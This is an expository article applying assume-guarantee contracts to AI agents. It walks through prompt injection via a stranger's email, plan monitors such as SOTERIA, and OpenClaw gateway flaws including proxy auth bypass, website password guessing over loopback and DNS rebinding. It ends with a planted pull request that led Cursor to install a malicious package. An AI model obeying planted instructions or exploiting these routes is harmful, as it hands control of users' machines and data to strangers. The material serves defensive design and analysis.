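- If d ≤ 20,000 and w = 1, the tool returns at most 4,000 words, all by staff. Both of the planner's conditions hold, so this case is acceptable.
- If d ≤ 20,000 and w = 0, the tool may return a passage by somebody else. The planner's assumption then fails, so the new assumption has to exclude this case too.

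The composed contract therefore assumes d ≤ 20,000 and w = 1, and guarantees k = 1. The planner's length limit has disappeared, because the tool's guarantee discharges it with 2,000 words to spare. The authorship condition has not. The tool only passes on whatever authors the collection has, so a condition on the planner's input has become a condition on the collection. (Saturation matters here. Without it, the formula would put every run with k = 0 into the composed assumption, whatever the collection contained.)

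In the original system, the collection is a staff document store whose longest document has 12,000 words, and only staff can add to it. Every behaviour of this store has d ≤ 20,000 and w = 1, so E ⊆ A holds. In the new system, the collection is a mailbox whose longest message has 3,000 words. This is even further below the length limit, but anyone who knows the address can write to the mailbox, so some of its behaviours have w = 0 and E ⊆ A fails.

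A single behaviour shows the failure. A stranger sends a 40-word email asking for this month's invoices to be sent to an outside address. The tool returns the email in a search, and the planner adds the step to its plan. This is a *prompt injection*, in which a model follows an instruction that someone planted in the data it reads. Here r = 40, v = 0 and k = 0. Neither component has broken its contract, because the tool's contract doesn't guarantee staff authorship for a mixed collection and the planner's contract guarantees nothing about text by strangers.

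### What a computer can do and what a person has to supply

A program can do all of this algebra once the contracts are written as formulas over named variables. *Pacti* (2023) notes that the standard definitions are hard to implement because they use arbitrary sets of behaviours, and it links them to such formulas. Composing the contracts and comparing 3,000 with 20,000 is then routine.

The program can't supply the variables v and w. Suppose the planner's author had thought only about length and had written the contract as "assuming r ≤ 6,000, guarantee k = 1". The composed assumption would then be d ≤ 20,000, the mailbox would satisfy it, and the program would approve the change. The mistake would be the claim that the planner satisfies its contract. The stranger's email is a counterexample to that claim, but testers who used only staff documents would never have seen one.

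*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) fixes a universe of behaviours before defining any contract. This choice determines what the model can describe. If behaviours record the length of a text but not its author, no assumption can mention the author, and no calculation will reveal that such an assumption is missing. A person has to ask who can write the text, so that question belongs on the integrator's list. Somebody also has to know that strangers can write to the mailbox.

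Once the contracts include authorship, the algebra can help with the repair. Incer and colleagues describe an operation called the *quotient*, which takes the contract for the whole system and the contract of the existing parts, and produces the specification of the missing part. For the mailbox, the whole system should guarantee k = 1 while assuming only d ≤ 20,000. The quotient then specifies a component that ensures w = 1, which is a filter that lets only messages written by staff into the searchable collection. It doesn't specify how the filter should recognise a message from staff, which is the hard part.

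Refinement is similarly useful when a supplier releases a new version of the search tool. A version that handles documents of 50,000 words and returns at most 3,000 words refines the old contract, so the integrator can install it without checking the planner. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger proved that this is safe even when separate teams refine several compatible contracts independently. A version that returns up to 5,000 words does not refine the old contract. It still suits this planner, but the integrator has to compose the contracts again to find that out. A third version might return a 500-word summary written by a language model instead of exact passages. This would look like an improvement and easily meet the length limit, but it would break the guarantee that v = 1 whenever w = 1, because staff did not write the summary.

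### Conditions on a call and conditions on a run

The precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer proposed for Ariane is a narrower kind of contract than an assume-guarantee contract. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) trace preconditions to Floyd-Hoare logic, in which a programmer states what must be true before a command runs and what will be true afterwards. This suits a program that does one thing at a time. When several programs run at once, one may change shared data while another is halfway through a command, so researchers added *rely conditions* on what other programs may do in the meantime. An assume-guarantee contract is more general still, because its assumption can restrict the environment's entire history.

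For the search tool, "the query is not empty" is a precondition that the harness can check from the arguments at the time of the call. It can't check "nobody rebuilds the index during a search" or "the access key stays valid until the task ends" then, because both depend on what happens after the call begins. Whether it can check authorship depends on what the tool returns. Plain text doesn't prove who wrote it, but if the tool attaches a reliable record of the author to each passage, the harness can check v = 1 before every call to the planner. The assumption about the environment then becomes an ordinary precondition.

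Recent agent systems use both kinds of condition. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool a contract that applies to one call, regardless of the rest of the run. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. *SOTERIA* also adds separate policies for sequences of calls. One airline policy lets the agent cancel a reservation only if an earlier call has confirmed that the passenger has not flown on it, so a cancellation that satisfies every condition on its own inputs could still break the policy.

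SOTERIA has a language model write a plan, which an automated verifier checks against the contracts and policies before the agent calls any tool. A monitor checks each call again while the agent works. On 207 tasks, agents built on four models had 100% conformance to the written policies, compared with at best 93% for other methods, and they completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives. The perfect conformance is not very surprising, since the monitor blocks any call that would break a written policy. The improvement in completed tasks is more informative, because blocking calls could easily have left the agents stuck.

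He and colleagues had a language model draft the contracts and policies, but people then went through the airline's and other policy documents clause by clause to find what the draft had missed. Their monitor also stops the run if a tool breaks its own postcondition, because the plan's verification relied on that postcondition. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply the full assume-guarantee definition to an agent's sequence of tool calls, though they describe this as only a first step toward composing and refining contracts for agents.

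### Computing an assumption from a component's model

For some components, a program can compute the assumption, so a person doesn't have to write it. *Assumption Generation for Software Component Verification* (Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Barringer, 2002) describes such a program, built for work on autonomous software at NASA. The program needs a diagram of the component's states and the actions that lead from one state to another. It also needs a property that the finished system must have.

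Their main example is a program that writes to shared data. It acquires a lock that only one program can hold at a time, enters a *critical section* in which it changes the data, leaves the section and releases the lock. The environment may also acquire the lock and enter a critical section of its own, in any order it likes. The required property is that the two are never in their critical sections together. The method has three steps:

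1. Combine the component's diagram with the property, and add an error state for every violation. Treat the component's internal actions as moves that the environment cannot control.
2. Work backwards from the error state. If the component could reach it from some other state through internal actions alone, no environment can prevent the error from there, so mark that state as an error too. If the marking reaches the starting state, no environment can ensure the property.
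3. Otherwise, remove the error states and every action that leads to them. If a sequence of environment actions might or might not end in an error, treat it as one that does. The remaining sequences are the assumption.

In the example, if the environment enters its critical section without the lock, the writer can still acquire the lock and enter its own section, so step 2 marks this state as an error. The resulting assumption is that the environment enters its critical section only while it holds the lock. This is the *weakest* assumption that ensures the property, so it rules out only unsafe environments, and an integrator can safely reject any environment that fails it. If the property holds whatever the environment does, the program reports that no assumption is necessary.

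The method needs a model of the component because step 2 follows every path the component might take. Somebody also has to choose the property, and the answer can include only actions in the diagram. If the planner's diagram had a "receive text" action but did not distinguish staff from strangers, the program could not produce the authorship condition. It might report that no environment was safe, which would at least be a warning.

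*Interface automata*, which de Alfaro and Henzinger introduced in 2001, include the assumption in the component's state diagram. Each state shows which inputs the component accepts, and the environment must not send any others. For example, a mailbox tool might accept "search" only after "open" and before "close". Given the diagrams for two components, a program looks for states where one could send an input that the other does not accept. The components are compatible if some environment can prevent them from reaching any such state. This works well for rules about the order of calls, which programmers often leave in a tool's documentation, but someone has to draw the diagram or derive it from the code.

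Nobody has a diagram of this kind for a large language model, but an integrator can model the ordinary software around it and treat the language model as part of the environment, able to request any tool call at any time. This assumption seems about right for a model that reads text from strangers, although Giannakopoulou and colleagues considered an unrestricted environment overly pessimistic for most components. If an authorizer still blocks every deletion the user hasn't approved under this assumption, that guarantee does not depend on how the language model behaves.

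### Components that assume each other

Agents often depend on one another, so one component's guarantee may rest on an assumption that another component satisfies, and vice versa. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe this mutual dependence as a known source of unsound reasoning. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) uses a small example to show when reasoning from mutual dependence is sound. One process controls a variable c and repeatedly copies d into it. The other controls d and repeatedly copies c into it. Both variables start at 0.

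Suppose one process guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the other guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is always 0. Both guarantees hold in the combined system. For one to fail, some process would have to be the first to change its variable. The other variable would still be 0 at that moment, so the process's assumption would still hold and the change would break its contract.

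Suppose instead that each process guarantees that its variable will *eventually* become 1, assuming that the other variable eventually does. The same two processes satisfy these contracts. For example, the first process would copy d if d ever became 1. Yet when they run together, both variables stay at 0 forever, so neither guarantee is met. The earlier argument no longer works because there is no moment at which either process breaks its guarantee.

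"Always 0" is a *safety property*, meaning that any failure happens at a definite moment, whereas "eventually 1" can fail without any such moment. Similarly, two agents that each promise to finish once the other has finished may wait for each other indefinitely. Giving each agent a deadline turns the promise into a safety property, so an agent that only waits breaks its contract when the time runs out.

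Suppose one component guarantees X assuming Y, and the other guarantees Y assuming X. Their saturated guarantees are X ∪ ¬Y and Y ∪ ¬X. The composition formula intersects these, which leaves the behaviours in which both X and Y hold and those in which neither does. The formula therefore does not imply that both hold, even when that conclusion is sound. Ruling out the case where neither holds requires an argument about which component could fail first.

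For that argument, Abadi and Lamport needed a contract in which the guarantee stays true for at least one step longer than the assumption. This is stricter than "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee", which lets a component break its guarantee first, as long as the environment breaks the assumption later. Under the weaker contract, an agent that assumes a valid access key throughout the run could send a forbidden email on Monday and still satisfy the contract because the key expired on Friday. A contract for an agent that runs for weeks should probably use the stricter form.

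The sound pattern also requires that the assumption hold at the start and that no other input can break it. Suppose two agents exchange notes, and each passes on only staff-written text as long as it has received only staff-written text. If both start with staff documents and have no other source of text, a stranger's text can never enter the exchange. If an integrator then connects one of them to a mailbox, a single email from a stranger can break the assumption for both.

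### A language model as a component

The planner's contract guaranteed k = 1 outright, but nobody can prove this for a language model, because the model has no specification in Jackson and Zave's sense and its answers vary. Its developers can instead offer a measured rate, such as the share of test cases in which it behaved correctly. The contract then guarantees that the model behaves correctly with about that probability, on the assumption that the conditions of use match those of the test.

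In refusal training, for example, developers train models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. Suppose they test a model on 300 harmful requests in a chat window and it refuses them all. If the tests were independent, they can be 95% confident that the model would fail on no more than about 1% of similar requests made under the same conditions. Several of those conditions change when somebody puts the model in an agent.

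| | In the chat test | In a persistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | A person typing to the model | Possibly a web page, an email or another agent |
| How it arrives | Complete, in one message | Possibly in pieces, over many steps |
| What surrounds it | Little or no other text | Long instructions, tool results and notes |
| What a failure looks like | Harmful text | A tool call that may seem harmless by itself |

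Each of these differences is a reason not to assume the 1% figure holds in the agent, though none proves that the model will refuse less often there. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) cite results from a benchmark called AgentSafetyBench. None of the sixteen popular agents tested had a safety score above 60%, and the scores were 68.4% for safe content but only 30.4% for safe behaviour. We would expect this gap if training aimed at text carried over badly to actions. It is weak evidence about refusal training in particular, because the two scores do not compare the same request in chat and in an agent. Bensalem and colleagues also caution that the failures have no single cause.

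A direct test would be to give one model the same harmful requests in chat and with tools, and count those it refuses in chat but carries out with tools. An integrator can run a small version of this test before reusing a model, using harmless copies of the real tools. The contract should record the result and the test conditions, including the model version, instructions, tools, context length and sources of the text.

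### Putting probabilities into contracts

Researchers have tried to add probabilities to the theory of assume/guarantee contracts since at least *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008). Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) adapts the idea to agents. As Bensalem and colleagues describe it, an agent meets a contract with parameters (p, δ, k) if the contract holds over windows of k steps with probability at least p and statistical confidence 1 − δ. Bhardwaj's method detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed.

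The length of the window matters a lot for a persistent agent. If p is 0.99 and k is 20, a run of 10,000 steps contains 500 windows, and a contract that allows a 1% failure rate in each window allows about five failures. That may be acceptable when a failure means untidy formatting, but not when it means a wrong payment.

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of protection, each with its own probabilistic contract. The *user layer* checks a plan against the user's intentions and the relevant rules. The *operational layer* checks whether the system is certified to handle the current situation. The *functional layer* controls actions as they happen. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three residents. The user layer rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours, the operational layer blocks a visit to a room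 where a medical procedure is under way, and the functional layer stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor.

They argue that agents need at least three layers because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. This is convincing as a reason to check at three times. It is less clear that a software agent needs the functional layer as they describe it, since much of that layer concerns collisions and physical force. Their arithmetic applies more widely. If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities p_U, p_O and p_F, the probability that all three do so is at least

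p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

With 0.99 for each layer, this gives 0.97. The bound needs no assumption that the layers fail independently, because the total chance of a failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. An exact figure comes from multiplying conditional probabilities:

p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has succeeded, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer succeeds when both other layers have. If these three numbers are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.99, the result is about 0.960. If the true value of the middle one is 0.94, the result falls to about 0.921, so an error of four percentage points in one measurement causes an error of almost four points in the result.

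Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This bound is wrong if all three layers can fail at once. For example, if they always fail together, on 10% of runs, the system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, or perfect safety. Subtracting the probability that all three fail together corrects the error. The case is realistic, because the paper warns that layers built on the same language model may fail simultaneously. An integrator should use the simple bound unless there are good measurements of joint failures.

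Even a correct bound is only as accurate as the rates used to compute it. Bensalem and colleagues point out that developers must measure the rates again whenever they change the model, even if the contracts stay the same. Standard statistical methods also assume independent samples, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. Methods for dependent data exist, but nobody has yet extended them to runs of varying length through several layers.

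Conditions may also drift after the measurement. In the classical theory, even a small violation of the assumption cancels the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation. That requires a way to measure how far a situation is from the assumed one. Such a measure is feasible for speed or temperature but does not yet exist for the meaning of text. It would be especially difficult to develop for authorship, since a stranger's email can match a colleague's word for word.

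Attackers create a different problem, because a measured rate describes typical inputs and an attacker can choose unusual ones. If a model resists 99% of planted instructions in a test, an attacker who can send a thousand variations will probably find one that works. For the planner with a mailbox, a rate measured on staff documents therefore gives no useful bound, and a rate measured on a fixed set of attacks gives only a rough one. If a mistaken step could do serious damage, the integrator should put the guarantee in ordinary code, for example in an authorizer that refuses any payment the user has not approved. The authorizer's contract can then hold for every plan the model might produce.

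## Checking the assumption that a connection is local

The *loopback* address, usually written 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", lets programs on one computer reach each other without using an outside network. A program that listens only on loopback can't receive a connection directly from another machine. Developers have therefore often assumed that a loopback connection comes from the computer's owner and relaxed security checks for it.

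This was reasonable for a developer's tool on a laptop, because usually only one person uses the laptop and any program they run can already read their files, so a password adds little protection. OpenClaw, the personal agent whose trust boundaries Zhang and colleagues mapped, started with the same assumption. Its *gateway* is a server that authenticates connections, passes messages between chat apps and the agent, and sends commands to connected devices, so anyone who controls it controls the agent. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) notes that trusting local connections suited the command-line tool, Mac app and dashboard that were meant to use the gateway.

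For a connection c, the assumption is

loopback(c) ⇒ owner(c)

Here loopback(c) means that connection c comes from a loopback address, and owner(c) means that the machine's owner wants the request made. The gateway can read the address but can't determine from it what the owner wants. Inferring owner(c) from loopback(c) requires that the program that opened c is running on the same machine and acting for the owner. The first condition almost certainly holds because the operating system enforces it, but the second fails whenever the program passes on a request from somebody else, as reverse proxies, web browsers and browsing agents do.

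### Reverse proxies

People who want to reach their agent from elsewhere often put a *reverse proxy* in front of it, a program that accepts connections from the internet and forwards them to another program. If the proxy and the gateway run on the same machine, every forwarded request reaches the gateway over loopback. The proxy can record the visitor's real address in a *header*, a line of information attached to the request, but the gateway has to use that header.

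In *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)* (2026), a note on a code change dated 26 January, O'Reilly explained that OpenClaw's gateway treated all outside visitors as local if they came through a reverse proxy that the operator had not listed in the gateway's settings. These visitors could skip authentication and have their devices approved automatically. After his change, a request with forwarding headers no longer counted as local unless the operator had configured a trusted proxy.

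By then many gateways were exposed. Constantinescu's *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (2026), which uses two of OpenClaw's earlier names, reported hundreds of control panels open to the internet. In *Caught in the Wild*, Fogel and Cohen (2026) described setting up a decoy gateway that received its first probes within minutes. They also noted that the real gateway had authentication off by default until late January.

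O'Reilly's change corrected the assumption in only one place. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) described the same mistake in the code that receives messages from BlueBubbles, one of the messaging services OpenClaw supports. That code accepted any loopback request without checking the password, so a stranger could send forged messages through a proxy.

Relying on a proxy also adds the assumption that requests from the proxy's address come from the proxy. A proxy on the same machine shares the address 127.0.0.1 with every other local program. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.18 let any of those programs pose as the proxy and claim to be a particular user. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* describes a related flaw, in which the gateway skipped its check on which website had sent a request if the request came through a trusted proxy. An untrusted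 web page could then use the identity the proxy had confirmed for the visitor.

### Web pages that connect to the visitor's own machine

A browser on the owner's machine runs code from every website the owner visits. Browsers limit what this code can do with other sites, but they let it open a *WebSocket*, a two-way connection, to a program on the same machine. The program can protect itself by checking the Origin header, where the browser records the site the code came from.

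Oasis Security found that a malicious website could use such a connection to take over an OpenClaw gateway. The gateway required a password, but it didn't limit wrong guesses from loopback, and a test page made hundreds of guesses per second. The gateway also approved new devices from loopback without asking the user. A page that guessed the password could give the agent instructions and run commands on connected devices. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours.

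Oasis Security wrote that the attack required no user interaction. OpenClaw's own advisory, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4*, says the attack works only if the gateway uses a password, the password is guessable, and the victim opens the attacker's page. This is a fair correction, since guessing would not have worked against a long random token, although opening a web page is not unusual.

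Several accounts give this flaw the wrong CVE number, the identifier used in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Oasis Security's disclosure gives no number. Hackread's *ClawJacked Vulnerability in OpenClaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Agents* calls it CVE-2026-25253, and *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also attaches the name "ClawJacked" to that number. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats the takeover and a different flaw as one.

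The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has separate entries for the two flaws. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) covers the one disclosed by the security firm depthfirst, in which OpenClaw took a gateway address from a link and sent the owner's access token there. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) describe this flaw correctly in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*. The takeover matches NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail*, which covers websites guessing passwords over loopback. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.2.25* supports the match by crediting that report to "luz-oasis".

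Version 2026.1.29 fixed the token theft, and version 2026.2.25 fixed the password guessing. Someone who confused the two could install a version from early February and mistakenly think they were safe from the takeover.

The token theft also involved the browser. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) warns that listening only on loopback gave no protection, because the victim's own browser made the connection. Similar flaws affected OpenClaw's browser tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026) describes a service that let websites connect over loopback without a token and read data from other tabs. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* describes another service that let websites open tabs and change cookies.

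Local tool servers can have the same problem. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. In an attack called *DNS rebinding*, an attacker changes the address behind a domain name to that of the victim's machine. The browser may then treat a local program as part of the attacker's website and let the page read the program's replies. A server can block this attack by refusing requests addressed to unrecognised domain names.

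According to *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), the MCP toolkit for the TypeScript programming language left protection against this off by default until version 1.24.0. *MCP-38* (2026) lists communication between websites and local tool servers as one possible consequence. A developer who built a server with the old toolkit could inherit the assumption that connections are local without writing any network code, and would need to update the toolkit to get the fix.

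### Containers

A *container* packages a program with its own files and, usually, its own private network. Inside it, the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, normally refers to the container rather than the whole computer. A gateway that listens only on that address can't receive connections forwarded from the host, so container versions often listen on every available network interface, written 0.0.0.0. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* gives 0.0.0.0 as the default when the gateway detects that it is in a container, and loopback as the default on an ordinary computer.

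Other containers on the same network can then connect, as can any machine with a route to the container. These connections don't come from loopback, so the formula above may still be true, but the assumption that *every* connection comes from loopback is false. A firewall may not block these connections, because Docker, a widely used container system, sends traffic for published ports through different rules from those that normally protect the host. Some containers instead share the host's network, which changes the meaning of 127.0.0.1 again.

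Counts of exposed gateways from scans in February 2026 differ widely. A report reposted by HEAL Security gives 42,900 addresses in 82 countries. Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026) gives more than 135,000 instances, a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. Both cite the security company SecurityScorecard. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* mentions "tens of thousands" and classifies 35.4% of deployments as vulnerable. One address can host several instances, which may explain part of the gap. None of these figures measures break-ins.

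According to the report that HEAL Security reposted, a default of 0.0.0.0 was at fault, while Oasis Security says the default was loopback. The special default for containers might explain the disagreement, but OpenClaw's current documentation doesn't show what older versions did.

### An agent that browses the web

Checking the Origin header may not be enough when an agent browses from the same machine. AutoGen Studio is a Microsoft tool for prototyping agents. Its developers added a service that starts MCP tool servers and restricted it to connections whose Origin header named the local machine. Microsoft (2026) showed how a web page could get past this check and run commands on a developer's computer if an agent there opened the page.

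Microsoft considers the check adequate for a person, because the browser would name the outside website in a header and the service would refuse the connection. But it says that anything an agent loads "inherits the localhost identity". This explanation seems incomplete, because an automated browser normally also names the site a script came from, so the service should still have refused a page from elsewhere. The page may have passed because Microsoft's demonstration ran on a single workstation. The check is still inadequate for agents that can run code, which Microsoft also mentions, because a program outside a browser can put any name in the header.

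AutoGen Studio had two further flaws. Its authentication layer skipped the service because the developers expected the service to check users itself, but it never did. Turning on authentication therefore protected other parts of the program but not this service. The service also ran any command it received, with no list of permitted programs.

The layer protects the whole program only if the service authenticates its own users, which the service did not guarantee. Composing the contracts for the layer and the service would have left this assumption unmet, so a reviewer could have found the missing authentication without knowing who would use the program or where.

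Microsoft says the developers fixed the problem before any packaged release, so it affected only people who built the program from source while it was present. Requests to the service now go through normal authentication, and the command to run no longer comes from the connection's address.

### The advisory record

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 OpenClaw security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 of them by 16 February. Another 150 followed in the rest of that month, and 247 in March and early April. Zhang and colleagues had already drawn on OpenClaw's advisories to build ClawAudit.

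| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming chat messages | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Passing requests to tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and links between agents | 6 | 1.3% |

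The gateway also had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. Only some of these involve loopback, and the numbers partly reflect where researchers chose to look. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified reports of OpenClaw security problems by type of weakness instead. Access control failures were the most common, at 35.3%, followed by exposure at 18.4% and injection at 16.7%. The access category includes agents that exceeded their permissions, so it also covers much more than loopback.

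Suwansathit and colleagues traced many of the flaws to a design in which each part of OpenClaw runs its own trust checks. This would explain why developers had to correct the loopback assumption separately in the gateway, the BlueBubbles code and the browser tools. If a single function had checked whether a connection was local, they could have fixed the assumption in one place.

Writing the assumption down was not always enough either. OpenClaw could receive messages through Twilio, a communications service, and had an option that skipped the usual signature check for loopback connections. The documentation described this option as "less secure", but operators could not tell from that when it was unsafe. A contract would have needed to include the condition that nobody else could send a request through a local program.

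### What OpenClaw now enforces

OpenClaw's documentation now sets out three rules that bear directly on the assumption:

- Forwarding headers cancel a loopback connection's local status.
- If the gateway uses a token or password, it refuses requests from a proxy on the same machine that the operator has not configured. This applies wherever the gateway handles authentication itself. Some plugins check requests in their own way.
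- The gateway won't start on an interface other than loopback unless the operator has set up authentication.

The assumption behind local status is now

loopback(c) ∧ ¬forwarded(c) ⇒ owner(c)

where forwarded(c) means that the request carries forwarding headers. This is weaker than the original assumption, because a forwarded request no longer has to come from the owner. More environments therefore satisfy it. The cost is that some proxies won't work until the operator configures them, but an error at that point is better than silently treating strangers as local.

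The startup rule comes closest to checking an assumption automatically. Before the gateway accepts any connection, it checks where it will listen and whether it has authentication. Nobody has to remember to compare the new environment with the old one, as somebody should have done for Ariane 5. The gateway can't check the rest of the network this way, including whether a firewall works or which other containers can reach the gateway.

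OpenClaw has tightened other defaults. It requires authentication, and setup generates a token even for loopback. It limits password guesses from websites, with a separate limit for each site. It imposes increasing delays on other loopback connections after wrong guesses but never locks them out, since that could keep the owner out. According to the documentation, these delays won't stop an attacker who can open many local connections at once.

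The gateway still automatically approves new devices that connect directly over loopback. It relies on forwarding headers to detect a proxy, and some proxies add these only if the operator configures them to. Proxied requests without the headers could still look local, although they would need a valid token or password by default.

### Would a contract have caught these failures?

Whether a contract helps depends on when the assumption became false and who knew enough to notice.

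| Case | When the assumption failed | Who could have noticed | What still requires trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy in front of OpenClaw | When the operator connected the proxy | The operator | The proxy reports visitors honestly, and local programs don't impersonate it |
| Website reaching OpenClaw | At installation, on any computer used for browsing | OpenClaw's developers | Local programs don't abuse access to loopback |
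| OpenClaw in a container | When other machines or containers could reach it | The operator, if told about the default | The firewall and container network work as intended |
| Agent beside AutoGen Studio | When both ran on one machine | The developer who combined them, and AutoGen Studio's authors | The agent can't use the developer's credentials |
| MCP server built with the old toolkit | When it ran where a browser could reach it | The toolkit's authors | Local programs don't misuse a server without authentication |

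A contract would probably have helped most in the proxy case. O'Reilly's note shows that the dangerous setup was easy to describe, and the operator knew that a proxy was there. If the contract had included the line "No program on this machine forwards requests from other people", the operator would have known what to check. But the operator would still have had to read it, so refusing requests from unconfigured proxies is better than relying on a document.

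The website takeover is a different kind of failure, because the assumption that only the owner's programs connect over loopback was already false before OpenClaw. Laptops had long had browsers, through which a website could reach ordinary developers' tools, though it might find only a preview of an unfinished page. OpenClaw made the same assumption for an agent with access to messages, files and commands. Its developers could have written the assumption in a contract and still believed it. They needed to ask who can cause a local program to open a connection, which is part of the reachability question in the integrator's list.

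An integrator can also test this assumption before deployment by trying to connect from another machine, another container, another user account and an unrelated web page, and confirming that the component never treats these as the owner. These few routes are easy to reproduce, unlike months of messages from strangers. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends a similar check after every change that makes the gateway easier to reach. The operator confirms that an authorised connection succeeds and an unauthorised one fails, and records any remaining warnings.

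A connection that passes the test may still come from an untrustworthy program on the same machine. OpenClaw's documentation says that its login through Tailscale, a private networking service, doesn't protect against hostile local programs when no token is required. It also says that one gateway is not a security boundary between users who might attack each other, and recommends separate gateways and credentials for them, ideally with separate operating-system accounts or machines.

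The same advice applies to an agent that browses the web. If it runs under its owner's account, it may be able to read the file that holds the gateway's token. A stranger who took control of the agent could then make a request with the correct token, and the gateway could not distinguish that request from one the owner wanted. Microsoft recommends running the agent's browser under a different account, or in a container or virtual machine. This helps only if the integrator also keeps the owner's credentials out of the agent's reach.

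## Checking the assumption that inputs come from a trusted author

An input can come from the right program and still contain text that a stranger wrote. Bash, a program that runs commands on Linux and similar systems, had this problem for 25 years before anyone reported it. When one program starts another, it can pass on *environment variables*, named pieces of text that usually hold settings. In August 1989 Bash's lead developer, Brian Fox, added a way to pass a function (a named piece of code) from one copy of Bash to another through these variables. If any variable's value began with `() {`, the new copy read it as code. This was harmless as long as the user set the variables, because the user could already run any command.

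Web servers came later, and many passed requests to other programs through CGI, an interface that copies parts of each request into environment variables. The visitor controls some of those values, as Edge (2014) explained in *Bash gets shellshocked*. If the server started Bash while handling the request, Bash read the variables and, because of a bug, ran any commands that followed a function definition in them. A visitor could therefore take over a server by putting code in a request. Stéphane Chazelas discovered the flaw, now called Shellshock, in September 2014. MITRE's *CVE-2014-6271* (2014) lists several routes besides web servers, and in all of them someone with fewer privileges than the Bash process sets the variables it reads.

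A contract for Bash would have needed to state the assumption that anyone who can set the value of an environment variable is allowed to run commands. A web developer who read that would have known it was false for CGI. But Wheeler (2014) notes in *Shellshock* that Bash's documentation never explained how it passed functions, and he thinks that documenting this would probably have exposed the problem much sooner. Even with that documentation, some developers would have missed the problem, because programs in other languages often started Bash indirectly.

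The first patch stopped Bash from running commands after the function, but Bash still parsed as code any value that began like a function definition. About seven hours after the announcement, Tavis Ormandy showed another way to exploit this. The lasting fix, by Florian Weimer, made Bash accept functions only from variables whose names have a special prefix and suffix. Web visitors can choose the values of CGI variables but can't give them such names. The name therefore showed whether a visitor could have set the variable, so Bash didn't need to check whether the value was safe.

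### Why a model cannot tell who wrote a text

Agents often rely on a similar assumption. For a text x that the agent finds in a place p, such as a chat window or a project folder, it is

found(x, p) ⇒ entitled(author(x))

where entitled(a) means that the person a may give the agent instructions.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains that the harness joins everything into one long document, which the model continues. The harness can label a web page "for information only", but the model may still follow an instruction on that page.

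Better training makes this less common, but it can't make authorship visible in the text. Suppose an agent reads "Send this month's invoices to the new accountant" in two runs, and the owner wrote the sentence in one run while a stranger wrote it in the other. If everything else the model receives is also the same, it will respond in the same way, or with the same probabilities, in both runs, so it can't reliably obey the owner and ignore the stranger. The harness has to record who wrote the text and keep that record where the stranger can't forge it.

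### Components that gained new authors

NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* reports that Cursor, a coding assistant, had standing instructions to prefer reading a project's issues (reports of problems) and pull requests (proposed changes), both of which outsiders can write on a public project. The researchers planted an issue containing a request to run a command. A demonstration agent from Anthropic ran it, but Cursor recognised the danger and refused. The researchers then opened a pull request that added a malicious package to the project. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed the package to test the change, which gave the researchers control of the machine.

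Assuming that inputs come from a trusted author is more dangerous in an automated build pipeline, which tests and packages software without anyone present. If the pipeline starts an assistant whenever someone opens an issue, a stranger decides when the assistant runs and what it reads. The pipeline may also hold the keys for publishing the software.

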